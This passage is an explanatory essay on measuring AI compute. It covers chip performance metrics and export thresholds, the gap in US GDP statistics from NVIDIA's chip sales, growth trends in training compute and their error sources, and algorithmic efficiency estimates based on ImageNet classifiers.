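The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations. The rules also exclude speedups from sparsity. Because speed is multiplied by bit length, a chip gets no extra credit for working twice as fast on numbers half as long. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 whether calculated from its 8-bit speed (1,979 × 8) or its 16-bit speed. If a chip's number formats give different values, its TPP is the highest one.

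In October 2023 the US government set its main limit at a TPP of 4,800. The H20's TPP is 296 × 8, or about 2,400, so NVIDIA could export it to China even though, on paper, it was better than an H100 at generating text for a few users at a time. The government stopped those exports in April 2025. In January 2026 it issued a rule based on both TPP and memory bandwidth. Chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second became eligible for case-by-case licensing for China. Both the H100 and the H20 are within those limits.

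A limit on arithmetic alone might have been adequate if large training runs had been the only concern. But it restricted inference (running trained models) poorly, and manufacturers could design chips around it. A forecaster who uses TPP to track world totals has less reason to worry about such chips, since most buyers are not trying to stay below a limit.

### Can one number describe increasingly different chips?

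Chips can be compared without relying on specifications by measuring how fast they perform real work. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reports the first independent inference tests of the TPU v7, which compared it with NVIDIA's B200 and B300 using 8-bit numbers. The TPU delivered up to 50 percent more performance per dollar.

Measured speed has problems too, because it depends on the software and on how the operator arranges the chips. Google was replacing the software that connects TPUs to PyTorch, a widely used programming framework, so the same chip could become faster. SemiAnalysis called its comparison of the TPU with a 72-chip NVIDIA system "apples to bananas" because only the NVIDIA system divided the stages of inference among different chips.

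The same difficulty arises in training. An H100 at 40 percent utilization does the work of 16 of the V100s that trained GPT-3, based on the speed those V100s actually reached. That is about twice the number the peak-speed rule gives. Crediting this extra factor of two to both hardware and efficiency would count it twice.

Epoch AI has tried an intermediate approach, an index that combines a chip's arithmetic speed with its memory and its communication with other chips (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applied the index to sales data and found that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while total 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. These rates correspond to doubling times of about 5.4 and 8.7 months. If both rates held for three years, the first measure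 would grow more than 5 times as much as the second.

*The case for fine grain monitoring of AI compute advancement*, a LessWrong essay, goes further and argues that no small set of specifications will work as chip designs diversify. For example, a Groq chip keeps its memory on the processor and has none of the separate high-bandwidth memory that analysts usually track. It would add nothing to a total based on that memory, although it can move data far faster than an ordinary AI chip. FuriosaAI uses a different basic operation from the one in most AI chips, so operation counts are hard to compare. The essay proposes a separate model for each family of chips, covering the design, the manufacturing process and how operators use the chips.

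A commenter replied that a common unit is still possible. The commenter's measure, drawn from information theory, compares the most information a piece of hardware could move and process with what it achieves on a particular task. Placing memory on the processor changes the numbers but not the method. This measure would cover more designs than peak speed does, but what the hardware achieves still depends on the task.

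The simpler rule has a reasonable defence. Epoch AI applies it to chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei, which it believes make up the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power. The essay itself predicts that designs like these will remain dominant until about 2028. An inaccurate weight for one chip also has less effect on a large total. Epoch AI's spending figures imply that NVIDIA sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s in 2024. Raising the value of 1 million H20s from 0.15 to 1.2 H100-equivalents would increase the combined total from about 2.8 million to 3.9 million. This 37 percent increase is large, but much smaller than the eightfold increase in the H20's value.

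Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter, measured by peak speed, has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This figure is useful as long as readers understand that it describes arithmetic. It does not measure growth in the number of AI agents the world can run, which Li's index suggests has been much faster.

### The older problem of pricing computers

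Economists faced a similar problem well before AI chips. To know whether computers are getting cheaper, they have to compare prices over time, but a computer sold this year is rarely the same as one sold ten years ago. Two common solutions can give very different answers.

A matched-model index averages the price changes of models sold in both periods. This avoids comparing unlike products, but it can miss a price fall that occurs when a new model replaces an old one. For example, Epoch AI uses a price of $28,000 for an H100 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of 7 percent. Over the same period, buyers moved to newer chips, and the TPP they got for each inflation-adjusted dollar rose by 91 percent. The inflation-adjusted price of a unit of peak performance therefore fell by about 48 percent.

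A hedonic index uses prices to estimate what buyers pay for each characteristic of a product. For AI chips, a simple version would be:

ln(price) = *a* + *b* × ln(speed) + *c* × ln(memory bandwidth) + *d*ₜ

Researchers fit this formula to the prices of many chips. The constants *b* and *c* give the percentage by which price tends to rise when speed or bandwidth rises by 1 percent. The last term, *d*ₜ, shows how much cheaper or more expensive a chip with fixed characteristics is in period *t*. The fitted formula is in effect an equivalence function based on how the market values several characteristics. Its accuracy is limited by the choice of characteristics, and it can fail to separate quality from profit margins, as in the comparison of the H20 with the TPU v7.

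Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) reports that the price of an ordinary computer equivalent to a standard 2005 model fell by three-quarters by 2018, or about 10 percent a year. It adds that few people in 2018 would have wanted to buy that computer. Holding quality constant makes the comparison possible, but the computer being priced becomes less relevant over time.

The choice of method has a larger effect on the measured price of using AI models. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 prices for 3,208 models and estimated each model's quality from benchmark scores. The matched-model index fell by about 10 percent a year (0.10 log points), while the quality-adjusted index fell by about 52 percent (0.73 log points). The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per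 token.

Zhu's adjustment also depended on the choice of benchmarks. Removing those flagged for contamination (models may have seen the questions in training) hardly changed the ranking of models, but it shifted the yearly change in the price index by 0.49 log points, about two-thirds of the measured fall. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, and a benchmark can estimate that poorly even if it ranks the models correctly.

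Economists also have to choose a base period when they add computers to other goods. Suppose a country produces 10 units of computing at $10 each and 100 meals at $1 each. Later it produces 100 units of computing at $1 each and still produces 100 meals at $1 each. At the old prices, output rises from $200 to $1,100, or 5.5 times. At the new prices, it rises from $110 to $200, or 1.8 times. Both calculations are valid because people valued computing more highly relative to meals in the first period. The US national accounts take the geometric mean of the two growth ratios for each pair of neighboring periods and link the results in a chain, so no single year's prices determine the whole series.

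### NVIDIA's missing contribution to GDP

Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) estimates that official figures for US gross domestic product (GDP) miss enough AI hardware to understate growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the previous year. The cause is the way statisticians record trade in chips that American companies design but have made abroad. Falling quality-adjusted prices can also make a growing industry look small, because its revenue grows much more slowly than the quantity it produces, but they do not explain this gap.

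GDP is domestic spending plus exports minus imports. In Epoch AI's simplified example, NVIDIA pays a foreign manufacturer $10,000 to produce a chip and sells the chip abroad to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker adds $10,000 of its own work and sells the result to an American data center for $50,000. NVIDIA has contributed $30,000, but the accounts record nothing for it:

| Item | Consistent record | Actual record |
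|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data center | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| US exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| US imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Contribution to US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

Customs officials record no export, because the chip is already abroad when NVIDIA sells it. There is no export of intellectual property either, because nobody pays NVIDIA separately for the design. But the full price of the finished server, including NVIDIA's $30,000, counts as an import and is subtracted from GDP. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the accounts, confirmed this analysis to Epoch AI.

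The disagreement is partly about definitions. International guidelines would treat NVIDIA's sale as a US export, even though the chip never passes through the US. The bureau has not adopted that treatment because the data are hard to collect and some people objected that counting goods made overseas as exports would undermine efforts to promote American manufacturing. Those reasons could justify a narrower definition of exports, but not if the bureau also subtracts NVIDIA's share as a foreign product. Taiwan follows the international treatment and leaves NVIDIA's share out of its accounts, so no country's GDP includes that share.

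The 0.3-point estimate also has some measurement error. Nobody records the missing transactions, so Epoch AI used the operating income that NVIDIA reports in the United States as a proxy. If the missing amount stayed a fixed share of the economy, GDP would be too low every year but its growth rate would be correct. But NVIDIA's income has grown much faster than the economy, and if it keeps growing at the same exponential rate, GDP figures would understate growth by almost 2 percentage points a year by the end of 2028.

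## The growth of training compute, and when errors cancel

A GDP figure that is too low by the same percentage every year still gives the correct growth rate, and the same can be true of training compute estimates. Many of these estimates are rough guesses, but three successive fits, each covering more models than the last, estimated that the training compute of notable models grew by a factor of 4 to 5 per year.

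The series began with *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which covered 123 systems. Epoch AI has expanded that dataset ever since, and its *Inclusion* gives a total of 3,545 models as of June 2026. To find the trend, Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithm of notable models' training compute against their release dates. A model is notable if, for example, it set a record on a recognized test, attracted many citations or users, or cost a great deal to train. In early 2022, a fit to 98 models showed training compute growing by a factor of 4.4 a year. In May 2024, a fit to 333 models gave 4.1. The latest fit uses 428 models, the newest from September 2025, and gives 4.7, although the headline above it still has 4.4.

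Over ten years, growth of 4.1 times a year comes to a factor of 1.3 million, and 4.7 times a year comes to 5.3 million. Both are between six and seven orders of magnitude. The choice of models makes a larger difference, as Epoch AI found in its 2024 analysis:

| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
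| Ten largest at each date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Ten largest at each date, without two outliers | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Ten largest language models at each date | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| OpenAI's five flagship GPT models | Up to May 2024 | 10.9 | 4.0 to 62.6 |

The training compute of language models grew unusually fast because it started small and caught up with that of the largest AI systems around 2020. After that, its growth slowed to about the same rate as for other AI systems. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier growth figure of 9.5 would wrongly assume that language models were still catching up.

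The estimated growth rate also depends on how a frontier model is defined. In 2022 the researchers had included models whose compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year window. Applied to the 2024 data, that rule gives growth of 3.7 times a year, with an interval of 3.4 to 4.0. Taking the ten largest models at each date gives 5.3, with an interval of 4.9 to 5.7. The intervals do not overlap, although the data are the same. Each interval reflects only the statistical uncertainty within its definition.

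The two outliers in the table are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Go-playing systems from DeepMind. Most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Including them lowers the growth in compute of the ten largest models since 2018 from 4.2× to 3.3× a year, because they raise the starting point. In the data behind the latest fit, AlphaGo Zero is listed at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a tenth of the compute listed for a Google translation system released a year earlier. A model of that size could not have lowered the growth rate this way, so Epoch AI has probably revised the entry sharply downward since 2024.

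### Two ways to estimate a model's compute

If a developer reports its training compute, Epoch AI uses that figure. Otherwise it has to estimate one, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods. The first counts operations. For every token of training text, a language model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes six in all:

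training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3, the result is 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

This formula is an approximation. The original Transformer of 2017 had about 213 million parameters and was trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the difference comes from the tables that convert tokens into numbers, which contain many parameters but require almost no arithmetic. For mixture-of-experts models, the formula should include only the parameters that each token uses.

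The second method starts with the hardware, as in the ImageGPT calculation:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

For GPT-3 this gives:

10,000 chips × 14.8 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.197 = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The results match, but this doesn't confirm either of them, because the utilization of 0.197 depends on the operation count and multiplying by it recovers that count.

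An independent check needs a utilization figure from other training runs. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends 30 percent for large language models, which would give an estimate for GPT-3 of 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 50 percent too high. The same guide attributes a figure of 25 percent for GPT-3 to Patterson and colleagues, although the chip speed they report implies just under 20 percent. When Epoch AI tried both methods on a few models, the results differed by no more than a factor of 1.7.

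Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because outsiders usually have to guess utilization. Software that records operations during a run can also be unreliable. Marius Hobbhahn measured utilization on a single chip and found values between 0.3 and 0.75 for most types of network, but below 0.04 for two. He thought the software had probably miscounted some of those two networks' operations.

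If a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits curves relating scores to training compute for models whose compute it knows, then uses them to find the compute that would explain the new model's scores. The comparison models must be about as efficient as the new one. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given score threefold each year, curves based on models a year older would overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of three. These estimates also can't be used to study how scores depend on compute, because they already assume that relationship.

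Epoch AI grades each entry by its least certain value. For training compute, the grades correspond to these 90 percent intervals:

- Confident: within a factor of 3 in either direction
- Likely: within a factor of 10
- Speculative: within a factor of 31

GPT-4 is a Speculative entry because Epoch AI had to infer its hardware and training time from secondhand reports. Its central estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the interval runs from 6.8 × 10²³, about twice GPT-3's compute, to 6.5 × 10²⁶, more than the largest training run in the data used.

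### Where a training run begins and ends

Even an accurate count depends on what people include in a training run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an association of large AI developers, proposes rules for some of the disputed items, and Epoch AI follows similar ones:

| Item | Usual treatment | How much the choice can matter |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calculations that save memory | Excluded | Up to about a third more |
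| Number format | All formats count equally | Fourfold between 32-bit and 8-bit numbers, if counted in bits |
| Failed runs and experiments | Excluded | 4 to 10 times as much, by cost |
| Reinforcement learning | Included | About a fifth more for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Generating synthetic data | Excluded by Epoch AI | About a quarter more for phi-4 |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | Excluded | About 25 times as much for Llama 4 Maverick |

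Developers repeat some calculations during training because storing every intermediate result would take too much memory. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. The Frontier Model Forum excludes repeated calculations from training compute because they do not make the model more capable. It also excludes discarded versions of a model because they are not part of the final product.

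Discarded work can cost far more than the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, and for 22.6 and 12.3 percent at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. A measure of what went into one model can reasonably leave out experiments, but a company planning to develop a new model from scratch also has to pay for failed attempts.

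Reinforcement learning once used so little compute that it could be ignored. According to Epoch AI, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute when legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act. Epoch AI adds the compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning together. It lists 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it from, so the later training added about 18 percent.

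Measuring training compute also requires deciding whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data. Microsoft's phi-4 was trained partly on text written by GPT-4o, and generating that text took the equivalent of about 25 percent of phi-4's pretraining compute. Epoch AI excludes this compute from the total but calls phi-4 an extreme case. The EU's AI Act includes such compute, whereas the former US executive order on AI did not.

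Distillation can change the total most of all. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth. Epoch AI estimates 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Maverick and 5.2 × 10²⁵ for Behemoth. There are at least three ways to calculate Maverick's training compute:

- Count only Maverick's own training, for a total of 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Add all of Behemoth's training, for a total of 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
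- Divide Behemoth's training equally between Scout and Maverick, for a total of 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A full account would also include the compute used to run Behemoth to produce the outputs that the smaller models learned from. A forward pass takes two of the six operations per parameter per token in the usual formula, so producing these outputs takes about a third as much compute as training Behemoth on the same tokens.

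Each method has an awkward consequence. The first leaves out Behemoth's training compute. The second counts that compute again for every model distilled from Behemoth. Under the third, Maverick's training compute would fall if Meta later distilled another model from Behemoth. Epoch AI's usual practice is also somewhat inconsistent, because it counts all of the base model's compute toward DeepSeek-R1 but none of Behemoth's toward Maverick.

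The trend for the largest models mostly avoids this problem. If Behemoth has its own entry among the ten largest models, its compute is already in the data, so it hardly matters how Maverick's compute is counted. This works only if outsiders know that the larger model exists and can estimate its size.

### Constant and random errors

The trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If every recorded value is wrong by the same factor *k*, then:

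log₁₀(*k* × *C*) = log₁₀ *k* + log₁₀ *C*

Every point moves up or down by the same distance, so the slope does not change. The only effect is to shift the date at which the line reaches a given level. If compute grows *g* times a year, the shift is:

shift in years = log₁₀ *k* ÷ log₁₀ *g*

When compute grows 4.1 times a year, a tenfold error shifts dates by about 1.6 years (1 ÷ 0.61, using base-10 logarithms). If the final run always used a tenth of a company's research compute, a chart of research compute would show the same growth as a chart of final runs but reach each level 1.6 years earlier.

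Random errors affect the slope, but they tend to cancel as the number of models grows. The standard error of a fitted slope is the typical vertical error divided by the square root of the number of models and by the spread of their dates. Dates spaced evenly over *T* years have a standard deviation of *T*/√12, so for *n* models:

standard error of the slope ≈ σ√12 ÷ (*T*√*n*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error, measured in orders of magnitude. If about two-thirds of the entries are within a factor of three of the truth, σ is 0.48. That value is between the Confident grade, whose 90 percent interval implies a σ of about 0.3, and the Likely grade, which implies about 0.6.

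Suppose that true growth is 4.1 times a year and every model would be exactly on the trend line if nobody made any errors. An analyst would then find a growth rate in these ranges 95 percent of the time:

| Period | 8 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.1 to 15 times a year | 2.8 to 6.0 times a year |
| 10 years | 3.1 to 5.3 times a year | 3.8 to 4.4 times a year |

A longer period helps more than a larger sample. Models spread over five times as many years make the slope five times as precise, while matching that precision within the original period would take 25 times as many models. Eight models over ten years therefore give a slightly narrower range for the slope than 100 models over two years.

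Models released in the same month differ enormously in training compute, and this matters more than estimation error. In Epoch AI's 2024 fit, the mean squared distance from the line was about 3.3, so a typical model was 1.8 orders of magnitude from the line, or a factor of about 65. Using this value in the formula, with 333 models over 14.4 years, gives a 90 percent interval of about 3.7 to 4.5 times a year, close to Epoch AI's published interval of 3.7 to 4.6. If threefold errors were part of this scatter, eliminating them would narrow the interval by only about 4 percent, so the wide error bars on individual entries are a minor problem for the long-run slope. The same fit for the period since February 2022 had an interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year, which is consistent with either a sharp slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

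Random errors cancel only if they are largely independent. If Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 0.3 for a hundred models and the true average was 0.4, the estimates would be too low on average, and adding more models would not correct this. Denain and Wu allowed for such shared errors in their simulation by drawing one utilization and one chip price for each trial and applying them to every model. Random errors in compute are more harmful in studies that use compute to explain performance, because they bias the estimated effect of compute.

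### Errors that drift

An error that grows or shrinks over time does change the slope. If the ratio of recorded to true compute doubles over *T* years, the measured annual growth factor is too high by a factor of 2^(1/*T*). If the doubling takes ten years, the measured factor is 7 percent too high, so true growth of 4.1 times a year appears as 4.4. If it takes two years, the measured factor is 41 percent too high, and 4.1 appears as 5.8. If the ratio halves instead, 4.1 appears as 3.8 over ten years and 2.9 over two. Collecting data on more models does not reduce this bias.

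Utilization is a mild example. In a study of the largest models, Epoch AI found utilization estimates for 22 of them, which rose by a factor of about 1.1 a year, with an interval of 1.0 to 1.2. An analyst who assumed the same utilization every year would therefore understate growth by about 9 percent a year. Ignoring utilization seems to have made little difference in the study, where multiplying chip speed, the number of chips and training time without adjusting for utilization gave growth of 4.27 times a year, compared with 4.17 for recorded training compute.

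Changes in number format can shift the meaning of compute counts over time, even when every count is correct. Most models before 2019 used 32-bit numbers, and some developers now train with 8-bit ones. Counting bits instead of operations would reduce measured growth over the whole change by as much as a factor of four. If the change took eight years, growth of 4.7 times a year would become about 4.0 times, but this would measure a different quantity, not correct an error. Epoch AI and the Frontier Model Forum both count operations, while the US export rules for chips include a similar weighting by bit length.

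The rules for including models can also change. In 2024, Epoch AI's criteria for a notable model did not include cost. Epoch now counts any model as notable if it cost more than $1 million to train or at least 1 percent as much as the most expensive model, whichever threshold is higher. Few early models were that expensive, so this rule mainly adds large recent ones and makes the trend line steeper. It may explain part of the rise in the estimated growth rate from 4.1 to 4.7 times a year.

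### Has the recent trend become less reliable?

Two changes since about 2024 could be causing a larger drift. First, developers disclose less. The fit leaves out models that have no compute estimate, and the data for the latest fit have no entry for GPT-5, Claude 4 or Gemini 2. The missing models come from some of the companies with the largest computing budgets, so they are not a random sample.

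The remaining entries include 54 models from 2024, with a median of about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 22 from roughly the first eight months of 2025, with a median of about 4.1 × 10²⁴. The median rose by less than a third, while the largest entry rose thirteenfold, from 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B to 5.0 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. The entries vary so much that 22 models are too few to show that typical growth has slowed. In addition, many of the 2025 entries are models whose developers published their designs, and these are often much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

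Missing models can make the measured slope too high as well as too low. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI concentrated on later training stages for a smaller model. Including GPT-5 would have made recent growth look slower than a line through GPT-4.5 suggests.

The second change is the growth of reinforcement learning. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for training models to reason was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed pretraining compute. If reasoning training rose from 5 to 50 percent of training compute over two years, an analyst who counted only pretraining would capture 95 percent of the true total at the start and 50 percent at the end. True growth of 4.1 times a year would then appear to be about 3.0 times a year.

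Epoch AI's definition includes reinforcement learning, which should prevent this error, but an outsider still has to estimate how much a developer did. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts at a task. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent utilization for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix. Someone who knew only the number of chips and days, and assumed 30 percent throughout, could overestimate the compute used for reinforcement learning several times over, so the error could go in either direction.

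A recently updated chart may not include recent models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute for the largest language models at 5 times a year since 2020, and another Epoch AI summary gives an interval of 4 to 6. But that summary still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. At 5 times a year, the largest run by November 2026 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI has not identified a run of that size.

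Estimates of growth before 2024 are much more secure. Epoch AI tested them by extrapolating from GPT-3 at a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year, which predicted that the largest model by March 2023 would use 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. The test is easier to pass than it looks, because the growth rates came partly from data on GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for the largest ones. Those rates would have predicted between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range that includes the GPT-4 estimate but is too wide for a company to plan a data center around.

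Company spending since 2024 provides a check on the growth of training compute that does not require estimates of individual models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on compute is growing by a factor of about 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI. Epoch AI also finds that performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year. Multiplying these rates suggests that available compute has grown by a factor of about 6 a year at Anthropic and 4.5 at OpenAI. Both results are compatible with training compute growing by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, but the companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. If the share used for final training runs has changed, training compute has grown at a different rate from available compute.

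Chip supply is also a reason for caution about extending the trend line. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing by a factor of 5 a year, those runs would have to double their share of new capacity each year, unless developers also trained for longer or used their chips more efficiently.

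## Matching a 2012 image classifier with less compute

Training compute measures how much computation went into a model, but not how efficiently the developer used it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) introduced the first widely used measure of training efficiency in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They measured how much compute newer methods needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. The compute needed fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 each year.

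### Holding the score constant

Researchers usually reported progress as higher test scores, regardless of how much compute they used. Such gains are hard to compare. A five-point gain in accuracy removes less than half of the errors if it starts from 89 percent, but almost all of them if it starts from 94.99 percent. Tests of translation or game playing use other units. When two methods reach the same score, the ratio of their training compute has no units, so it can be compared across tasks and with gains in hardware efficiency. Hernandez and Brown estimate that hardware became 11 times as efficient over the same seven years.

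Their test was ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The target was 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy, meaning that the correct label had to be among the model's five best guesses. They trained AlexNet and 14 later designs, mostly with publicly available code, and recorded how many passes through the 1.28 million training images each one needed. EfficientNet's developers supplied the figures for a sixteenth design. The calculation for AlexNet and EfficientNet-b0, including a factor of three for the work of adjusting the network, is:

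- AlexNet: 90 passes × 1.28 million images × 0.77 billion operations × 3 = 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP
- EfficientNet-b0: 4 passes × 1.28 million images × 0.39 billion operations × 3 = 6.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP

Six of the designs set a record for the least compute, on dates listed in OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020):

| Model | Date | Passes through the images | Billion operations per image | Reduction in compute |
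|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

GoogLeNet saved compute by needing far fewer passes through the training data than AlexNet, even though it used more compute per image. ShuffleNet's savings came mainly from using less compute per image.

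### Choices behind the factor of 44

Even with a fixed target, Hernandez and Brown had decisions to make. AlexNet reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62 passes through the training data and took another 28 to gain the last 0.3 points. If its developers had stopped at 62, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold, and the halving time would have been only about two months longer.

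The learning rate, which sets how strongly each batch of images changes the network, mattered more. The standard recipe cut it tenfold after 30 passes, and many of the newer models reached the target on pass 31. Hernandez and Brown replaced these sudden cuts with a gradual decline for every model except AlexNet. This often increased the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4, although it did not meaningfully change the models' final accuracy. If the gain were 22 or 11 instead of 44, the halving time would be about 20 or 25 months.

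Even "AlexNet-level performance" could refer to more than one accuracy. The original AlexNet paper reported 83.0 percent top-5 accuracy, about four points higher than that of the version Hernandez and Brown used as their target.

Because the result might depend on the accuracy target, OpenAI's researchers also tried 92.9 percent, the accuracy of a 2015 model, ResNet-50. They found a tenfold reduction in compute and a halving time of 17 months, close to the original 16. But OpenAI's table lists the compute for this comparison as 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days (one is a day of work at a trillion FLOP/s), which is a 23-fold reduction. If those entries are right and the tenfold figure is wrong, the halving time would be about 12.5 months. Because of this discrepancy, the check is weak evidence that the target hardly affects the halving time.

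### Easy and hard targets

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, argued that it matters a great deal. They estimated halving times for several levels of top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's best guess. AlexNet scores about 63 percent on this measure. The last column converts their halving times to yearly gains:

| Target accuracy | Halving time in months | Efficiency gain per year |
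|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | About 250,000 |

Newer methods save relatively little on an easy target, because older methods can reach it with a moderate increase in compute. The saving looks enormous when a hard target is nearly out of reach for older methods. Nearly all of the roughly tenfold range in halving times comes from the last row. For targets between 60 and 84 percent, the halving time changes by less than a third.

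The accuracy target also can't explain the whole difference between the two studies. At 60 percent accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's level, Erdil and Besiroglu's halving time is less than half of Hernandez and Brown's. Erdil and Besiroglu suggested that the earlier study had missed improvements in the software that runs networks on chips. This can explain only part of the difference, because faster software does not reduce the number of operations. It would affect the result only where researchers estimated compute from training time and an assumed utilization, as Erdil and Besiroglu did for some models.

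### Replacing the threshold with a statistical model

To avoid relying on one target, Erdil and Besiroglu collected the accuracy, training compute, training-set size and publication year of more than a hundred classifiers. They then fitted this model, with an added term for random variation:

accuracy = σ(*C*) × σ(*D*)

*C* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ × (year − 2012) + *a*₃ × ln(compute)

*D* = *b*₁ + *b*₂ × (year − 2012) + *b*₃ × ln(training images)

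The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Accuracy is a product, so a shortage of either compute or data limits it. When both are plentiful, the formula behaves much like a scaling law, with errors shrinking as a power of compute and of data. The year terms represent improvements in methods.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimated *a*₂ at 0.159 and *a*₃ at 0.154, so one year of progress raised *C* by as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or 2.8. At that rate, the compute needed for the same *C* halved about every 8.1 months. They also refitted the model to many random resamples of the data, which gave an average halving time of 9 months and a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. This is a yearly efficiency gain of about 2.5 times, with an interval of 1.4 to 10 that includes Hernandez and Brown's 1.7.

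This approach uses models at every level of accuracy and doesn't require a pass mark. But the result depends on the assumed formula, which also seems to cause most of the range in the threshold table. If the training set stays at 1.28 million images, σ(*D*) with the published coefficients limits accuracy to 85.6 percent in 2012 and 87.8 percent in 2022, regardless of compute. Solving the formula for the compute needed in those two years gives halving times of 7.7, 7.4, 6.7 and 5.2 months for the first four targets, almost the same as the published values. The 88 percent target is right at the limit, where a slight rise in the limit greatly reduces the compute required.

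That limit rises only because *b*₂, the yearly improvement in the use of data, is estimated at 0.019, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If *b*₂ were zero, every target below the limit would have the same halving time of 8.1 months. The tenfold range is therefore better understood as a consequence of the model than as five separate measurements. Controlled experiments give better evidence of threshold dependence. For example, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that one change in language-model design reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one.

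Fitting a model with seven parameters also requires more varied data than the history of ImageNet provides. In the LessWrong comments on *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a summary of the study, one of the researchers explained that more than half of the classifiers had used exactly the same training set, which makes the effect of data hard to estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu had to add assumptions about plausible parameter values, because without them about 5 percent of the resamples gave unrealistic results. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, since they had too few models from the early years to detect a change.

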